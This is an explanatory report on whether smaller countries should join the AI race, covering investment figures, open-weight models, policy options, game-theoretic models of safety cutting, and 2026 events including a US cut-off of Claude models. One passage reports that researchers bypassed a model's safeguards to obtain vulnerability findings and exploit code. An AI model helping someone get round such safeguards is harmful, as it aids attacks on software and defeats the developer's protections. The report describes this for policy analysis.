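# Should smaller countries join the AI race, and how could they do so responsibly?

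## What the AI race is and what choices a smaller country has

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and gain economic, military and political advantage from them. The United States and China lead it. Every other government has to decide how to respond, and the decision is hardest for middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, France and Canada. These countries have substantial wealth, skills or industry but no developer of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Some of their governments want to build competing models. Others would rather use American or Chinese models, or press for international limits on what anyone builds.

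### The prize, and the argument over the word "race"

Countries compete in AI partly for sales, productivity, better weapons and better intelligence gathering. The larger claims about what they could gain concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. If such systems could do AI research, each generation might build a better successor, and a lead of a few months might widen into lasting dominance. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance", and President Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing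 to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Observers disagree about how many AI races there are and who is in them. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into national security agencies, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. China may not be in the race that Washington describes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because American export controls deny them the best chips. DeepSeek's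 founder and Alibaba's chief executive are exceptions who do talk about AGI. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI that exists in practice is among mostly American companies.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the race metaphor. They argue that AI development has no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up often pulls competitors along because knowledge leaks. Their best example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that customers don't stay loyal to whoever was first. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most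 advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage rests on factories, capital and hard-won manufacturing skill. They also concede that self-improving AI could produce a durable lead if its gains compounded exponentially, but they doubt this would happen because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

If knowledge keeps leaking, a smaller country can follow at a distance, spend less and lose little. But if AI self-improvement locks in the leader's advantage, being six months behind may be worth much less than it seems, and the pressure to move quickly and weaken precautions is stronger.

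### What it takes to compete

A frontier model requires compute (the chips and data centres that train and run it), skilled people, data, a large and steady energy supply, and money. Compute is concentrated in a few countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPU clusters are large groups of AI chips working together). China held 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a data centre on a country's own soil may belong to one of them.

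Smaller countries have more room to compete on the other inputs: talent, data and energy. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, which gives other governments a chance to keep or recruit them. Japanese factories and machines have produced decades of data that no other country can easily replicate, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Gulf states have abundant energy.

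Money is where the gap is widest. Stanford HAI's figures for private investment in AI companies in 2025 run as follows.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 |
| China | 12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 |
| France | 4.4 |
| Canada | 4.3 |
| India | 4.1 |
| Germany | 3.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 |
| Singapore | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 1.8 |
| Japan | 1.1 |

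These numbers overstate the American lead over China because they leave out government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The numbers probably also understate AI spending in other countries where the state is a major investor.

Large technology companies' capital spending accounts for more of the cost of AI than private investment does. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. Much of that, though not all, buys AI equipment, and all four companies have signalled that they will spend more in 2027. In July 2026 the European Union opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, with up to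 €10 billion of public money and the hope of €20 billion or more from private investors. The whole programme comes to roughly a twentieth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. It is uncertain whether the companies can sustain this spending. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026.

### How far behind the free models are

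A country can get a model without training one, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, though they may keep the data and training code secret. The best of these models are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trailed by 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

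The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so an average is a steadier measure. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities in the spring of 2026, put the average gap since January at four months. The gap briefly looked even smaller in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, all these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

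As Brookings argues, cheap models a few months old weaken the commercial case for a country to build its own. A government can keep a model it has downloaded, but it still depends on a Chinese or American company to publish the next one.

### The ladder of choices

The options run from the most ambitious attempt to build to an outright refusal.

| Choice | What the country does | Example |
|---|---|---|
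| Build at the frontier | Trains models that match the best American and Chinese ones | No middle power alone; some propose a jointly owned laboratory |
| Build behind the frontier | Trains its own general-purpose models at lower cost and accepts a lag | South Korea's contest for national models; Mistral in France |
| Specialise | Makes one part of the supply chain that others cannot do without | The Dutch firm ASML's chip-making machines |
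| Use and test foreign models | Buys or downloads models, checks them and adapts them | Singapore |
| Abstain and seek limits | Builds nothing near the frontier and campaigns for rules on those who do | Supporters of an international limit |

A country joins the race only if it takes the first option, or takes the second and stays close to the leaders. A developer that aims to stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier is called a fast-follower. A country that takes only options from the last three abstains from building near the frontier, even if it buys, tests or regulates AI. Many governments combine several of these options.

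*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, examines how these countries can gain "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run or govern with limited dependence on foreign suppliers. It recommends four approaches: specialise, align, share and hedge. It assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese spending, so it doesn't include trying to do so as an option. It also leaves out limits on AI, because its subject is countries' control over the technology.

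A smaller country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain and make itself indispensable there. ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. A country that wants a similar position in the 2030s has to guess now which component will matter, invest heavily, and then keep what it has built. Chatham House cites Britain's loss of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a warning. Using this kind of leverage can also weaken it. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

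A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for access, investment and security. The United Arab Emirates had bargaining power because it could offer capital, energy and its location, and it became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House thinks alignment can be the most rational option for states with acute security threats or little technical capacity. The risk is that the partner may change its mind. In June 2026, for example, an American export-control order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

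Sharing means pooling money, computing and bargaining power, as European governments once did to create the aircraft maker Airbus. It could support a model behind the frontier or, in the boldest proposals, one at the frontier. Chatham House says the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader" and values sharing mainly as protection against coercion. Brookings proposes that middle powers share large training runs, computing and testing, with a focus on industrial AI, while each country controls its own applications. It estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says existing European and national funding can provide only tens of billions.

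Hedging spreads a country's dependence across several suppliers, though it may make all of them suspicious. Japan, for example, buys chips and cloud services from American companies, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and funds Japanese-language models for government. A country that hedges needs engineers who can make rival systems work together and officials who can write contracts that allow it to switch suppliers.

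Governments may find these approaches harder to mix than the lists suggest. Brookings discusses a draft US State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter concerns Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, recipients cannot combine the pact with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft never names China, and its wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

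### Not every smaller country has the same choices

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated funding for compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The larger middle powers, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France, have the most options because they have industries that can use AI, universities that can staff a laboratory, and tax revenues that could pay for a model less capable than the leading ones.

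Small rich states such as Singapore and the UAE have money, and Chatham House counts both as middle powers too, but neither has a large domestic workforce or home market. The World Economic Forum distinguishes countries that are rich in capital and energy but short of talent from those that have strong research institutions but little compute. The UAE fits the first description, and Switzerland is closer to the second. Small rich states can adopt AI quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the UAE use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States, so a country can lead in using AI without leading in building it.

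Low-income countries have far fewer choices. AI adoption rises with income per head, and a government that cannot guarantee electricity will not train a frontier model. Free Chinese models matter most in these countries, and Brookings notes that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets. Countries with factories but modest incomes can also take on part of chip production. Vietnam, for example, plans to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. For the poorest states, staying out of the race is hardly a decision. They would give up nothing by promising not to build frontier models, so their promise would probably count for less in a negotiation than the same promise from South Korea.

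### What "responsible" covers

Governments use the word loosely. It covers at least five separate obligations, and a programme can meet one while failing another.

Model safety comes first. Developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, fix what they can, and guard the parameters against theft. Testing matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Lawful data means that the developer had the right to use the books, images and personal records in the training set. Fair use, in the everyday sense and not the copyright one, means treating the people a system affects fairly. A system that helps to award benefits or screen job applicants should work in the languages those people speak and should not disadvantage some groups. Public accountability requires published contracts and test results, a named body that answers for the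 programme, and a way to appeal against decisions.

Military restraint means limiting AI in weapons and keeping a real human role in decisions to use force. Treating AI as a race makes this restraint hard to maintain. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

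How much each obligation matters depends on the choice a country makes. A government that trains a model is responsible for the training data. One that buys a foreign model usually cannot inspect that data, but it still decides whether the police, hospitals or the army may use the model. A country that supplies chips or lithography machines has to consider who receives them.

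## How racing changes what developers spend on safety

Safety work takes time, staff and compute that a developer could put into its next model. If one developer skips some of this work and gains a month, its rivals have a reason to skip some too, and all of them can end up taking risks that none would have taken alone. Writers on AI call this a race to the bottom, and a smaller country has to ask whether its entry would make that race worse. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, with some from one recent experiment and a handful of company decisions from late 2026.

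### A race in which skipping precautions buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that researchers still use as a starting point. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

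The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. A team that skips all precautions adds one point to its score. If µ is 0.5, the most skilled team possible is only half a point ahead of the least skilled, so a team that skips precautions can beat a more skilled team that takes them. If µ is 6, skipping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

The teams also differ from a single cautious developer in caring who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

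Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A company could be in this position even if it knows its staff and budget well, because it may have no idea how hard the problem is. Under this assumption, all teams face the same choice and settle on the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we can consider what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

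Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. If it wins, it expects s; if a rival wins, it expects s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut in safety is worth ε × se/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The cut therefore costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

At this level, no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise. For µ = 1, the formula gives these risks.

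| Number of teams | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams does harm here because it lowers every team's chance of winning. A team that expects to lose has less to fear from its own carelessness, but the reward for getting ahead stays the same.

### When a new entrant adds danger

That calculation treats every team alike because nobody knows who is ahead. But a country considering joining the race in 2026 is far behind, and everyone can see roughly how far.

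If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and sets its safety level at s. The second team can still win by setting its safety a little more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It gives up when s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e, capped at 1, without losing the race.

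A leader that is 0.6 ahead, with enmity e = 0.8, chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A new entrant that comes in third doesn't change that level, because the lead and the enmity stay the same. An entrant that comes in second, 0.2 behind the leader, cuts the leader's safety level to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 75%.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extra teams always add danger when capabilities are public, because they average over randomly drawn capabilities, and with more draws the top two teams are more likely to be close together. But a particular country's capability isn't drawn at random. If its model trails both the American leaders and the best Chinese developers, as any middle power's would today, its entry gives the leader no reason under the formula to cut precautions.

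This reassurance depends on the leaders knowing that the newcomer is far behind. A secret national programme could push them back towards the first case, where even a weak team counts as one more competitor. Published benchmark results help the leaders see the gap, but in this model more information can also raise the risk. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the risk is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability and 67% when both capabilities are known to both teams, because teams that discover they are close cut safety more.

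Newcomers can make the race safer when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams take risks. The strongest team wins, and it is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. But at µ = 1 and the same enmity, it rises from 56% to 72%. More entrants reduce the risk only when µ is high, meaning that skill matters far more than haste, and in that case the risk is already small.

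Two assumptions limit what a government can conclude from the model. The first is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so "a distant entrant changes nothing" applies only to the pressure on the leader. The entrant's own AI can still fail or help a criminal. The second is that the race has a finish line, which Arbel and Tokson dispute. Armstrong and colleagues' main practical advice is to encourage teams to merge. But if several trailing countries pooled their efforts and became a close second, the formula for public capabilities would predict that the leader would take less care over safety.

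### How much slower developers would go under a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies the harm from racing. He models three laboratories during what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to put into capability research. Arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee the prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three.

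When the laboratories race, they put half their compute into research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they put only 0.06% of their compute into research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

The gap comes from how each side values one more month of delay. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which reduces the total danger the laboratories build up over the period (the cumulative hazard). Under the common rule, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers this hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing laboratory demands much more:

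Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how strongly arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, the total is 8.3%, or 33 times the common rule's threshold. Of this, 0.25% comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5% from each laboratory bearing only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5% from competition for the prize.

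More laboratories raise the threshold and make each of them race harder.

| Laboratories | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

For this comparison, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, so adding a laboratory changes only the incentives. If each newcomer instead brings its own hazard, laboratories may slow down a little in response to a fourth or fifth rival, but total risk still rises with every addition from one laboratory to five. Gan also assumes that all laboratories have equal compute and start from the same position. A national programme with a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power doesn't meet those assumptions, so the results apply better to a fourth large American laboratory than to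 a Korean or Canadian follower.

The inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they would choose that share. His model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. A rule that cut research to 0.06% of compute is also hard to imagine in practice. When Gan limits the delay in arrival to a year, the best common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe.

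An alternative to a speed limit is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest for the prize would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance the whole industry, so it would have to weigh all of the added danger. In the model, the laboratories then slow to the coordinated pace voluntarily. In practice, companies keep much of their research private, and a finding released three months late gives its owner a three-month head start. Switzerland's Apertus, a model released with its code and documented data, comes closer to full publication than most, but a laboratory at the frontier would have to do the same for the incentive to change. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

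### Leaders that pause and followers that race

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, and the laboratories in Gan's fix their research share for the whole period. Real developers watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any moment, from a pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, below a firm's maximum speed. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

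Whether firms race depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with a single number, the effective hazard. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and two firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two thresholds, either racing or a safe pace can be an equilibrium. Firms may then race even if they prefer the safe pace, because each expects the other to race.

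In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows down and its rival is willing to pace itself afterwards, the leader gets lasting safety. If the rival will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. That small difference is enough to make the leader race.

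In the cautious equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Meanwhile, the leader either pauses or advances only as fast as safety does. Once they are level, both keep pace with safety. But if safety is too far behind at the start, the leader never stops racing.

This model gives a country that starts behind more reason for hope than a simple count of competitors would. Danger in the model depends only on the most capable firm, so a follower that moves fast but stays below the frontier adds none. Its effect on safety depends on how it behaves once it catches up. If it intends to keep racing, a leader that waits gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety.

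Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, so countries without a frontier laboratory can help by funding safety work. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for a time L before release, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that lead is three months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, who work inside companies and track unreleased models. Secrecy is safer in Armstrong's model because his teams cannot react to each other. When rivals can react, a firm seen speeding up invites retaliation, and the prospect of retaliation keeps both firms slow.

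### An experiment with paired players

Equilibrium models describe calculating players, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest received a prize of 100 units.

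A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting data, they registered two predictions, and both failed. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% version later. According to the test statistics, players chose Unsafe more often in that version than at the two higher risk levels, although one caption in the paper says the opposite.

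The findings in the title come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest result concerns imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was about average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002 in the fullest regression).

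The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind took more risks. Each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296). This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (−0.238, p = 0.113) when the researchers leave out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. The preregistered type of regression also gives a smaller coefficient for imitation (0.282, p = 0.057).

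The experiment moderately supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it provides only weak evidence that competitors who are behind start it. It cannot show how much competition increases carelessness, because every player had a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. A developer whose failures would mostly hurt other people has even less reason to hold back than those players did.

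### What companies did in late 2026

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of oversight: internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

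The accord sets no penalties. It also doesn't mention speed, so Gan expects laboratories to race as fast as before, since an audited laboratory would still gain as much from arriving early. He tests a generous version in which every laboratory raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%. The racing laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, taking the extra compute from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% with the same safety spending and a common limit on research. On these figures, audits are well worth having, but they don't slow the race as a limit would. Gan doesn't model how well the auditors would work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

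Anthropic went further on its own. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the decision; the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

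The delay had a tiny effect on the field as a whole. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors had made no matching commitment. In Gan's model, even a far more drastic step by one laboratory has a limited effect. If one of three laboratories cut its research almost to nothing for the entire takeoff period, the other two would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the industry would get about a quarter of the safety gain that a common rule would bring.

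A company that gives up six weeks in a close race is still evidence against the crudest version of the theory, in which competitors drop every precaution they can. The record from the year before is also evidence against it. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did this despite fierce competition, but nobody knows how much more they would have done without it, and most of these measures remain voluntary.

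### Why safety can pay

Drug companies also race to market, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, attributes this to the consequences of selling unsafe products. Regulators can keep an unsafe drug off the market, injured patients can sue, and the company can lose the trust of doctors and customers. These pressures limit how far companies will cut safety to get ahead.

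The same forces act on AI companies. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system wants one that won't leak its records, and a developer loses customers and political goodwill after a scandal. Askell and colleagues add that being first may be worth less than racing companies think. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and can wait until the rules are clear. They also point out that staff and managers often care about preventing harm for its own sake.

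They still judge the incentives for safety to be weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers can't easily inspect a model, and developers struggle to measure how dangerous it is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against extreme harm, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A catastrophe that costs a hundred times the company's value is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. Governments could set minimum safety standards, but a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another.

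The argument is strongest for everyday failures that customers notice quickly, such as unreliable answers or leaked data. It applies much less to the rare disasters that Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh consider. A smaller country can still use it as a buyer by demanding test results before signing a contract, even without a frontier model of its own.

### From firms to states

Armstrong's model is about "teams" of any kind, and its treatment of enmity suits states well. Enmity, e, is how much the second team minds the leader's success. When capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.25 if the runner-up is a bitter rival (e = 0.8), but chooses complete safety if the runner-up is an ally (e = 0.2). By this reasoning, a Canadian or Japanese laboratory close behind an American one would put less pressure on it than a Chinese laboratory at the same distance.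 However, the published model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it doesn't cover an entrant that is friendly to one leader and hostile to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. The pattern of waiting and catching up could carry over, and so could the harm from secrecy. States may be able to hide a military programme for longer than a company can hide a product it needs to sell, which would make it harder to keep development at a safe pace. The model's payoffs fit governments less well, because its firms seek profit while a government may care more about security than income.

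Gan's figures are the hardest to apply to states because he assumes a commercial prize and a common rule that someone can enforce. No authority can impose a research limit on the US and China, and a separate literature examines how states might verify a moratorium. The experiment used individuals acting as companies, so its results are at best suggestive of how cabinets or ministries would behave.

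The market also rewards safety less when the state is the developer. A treasury-funded national programme has fewer customers to lose, and the ministry that commissions a model may also be responsible for regulating it. Parliaments, auditors and courts then have to apply the pressure that buyers and insurers would put on a private firm. But a government that pays for a national model also sets the timetable. It can fund safety testing separately and delay the release if the tests go badly, which is much harder for a company with a rival a few weeks behind.

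## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest Claude models. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it strengthened the case for other countries to build their own models, because a cut-off that governments had mostly discussed as a theoretical risk had now happened.

### From limited release to recall

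Anthropic was already limiting access to its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in early April and believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By the start of June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among these countries.

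A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government's order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

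Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter could cover foreigners living in the United States because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so foreign governments had no official reasoning to challenge.

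Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a report from Amazon researchers triggered the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that when it repeated the exercise, less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, a Chinese supplier could have given foreigners anything dangerous that the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, although it adds that the Commerce Department's own testers judged Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

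American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as American, use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that controls stayed in place for everyone else.

On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for this, and argues that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one at a time.

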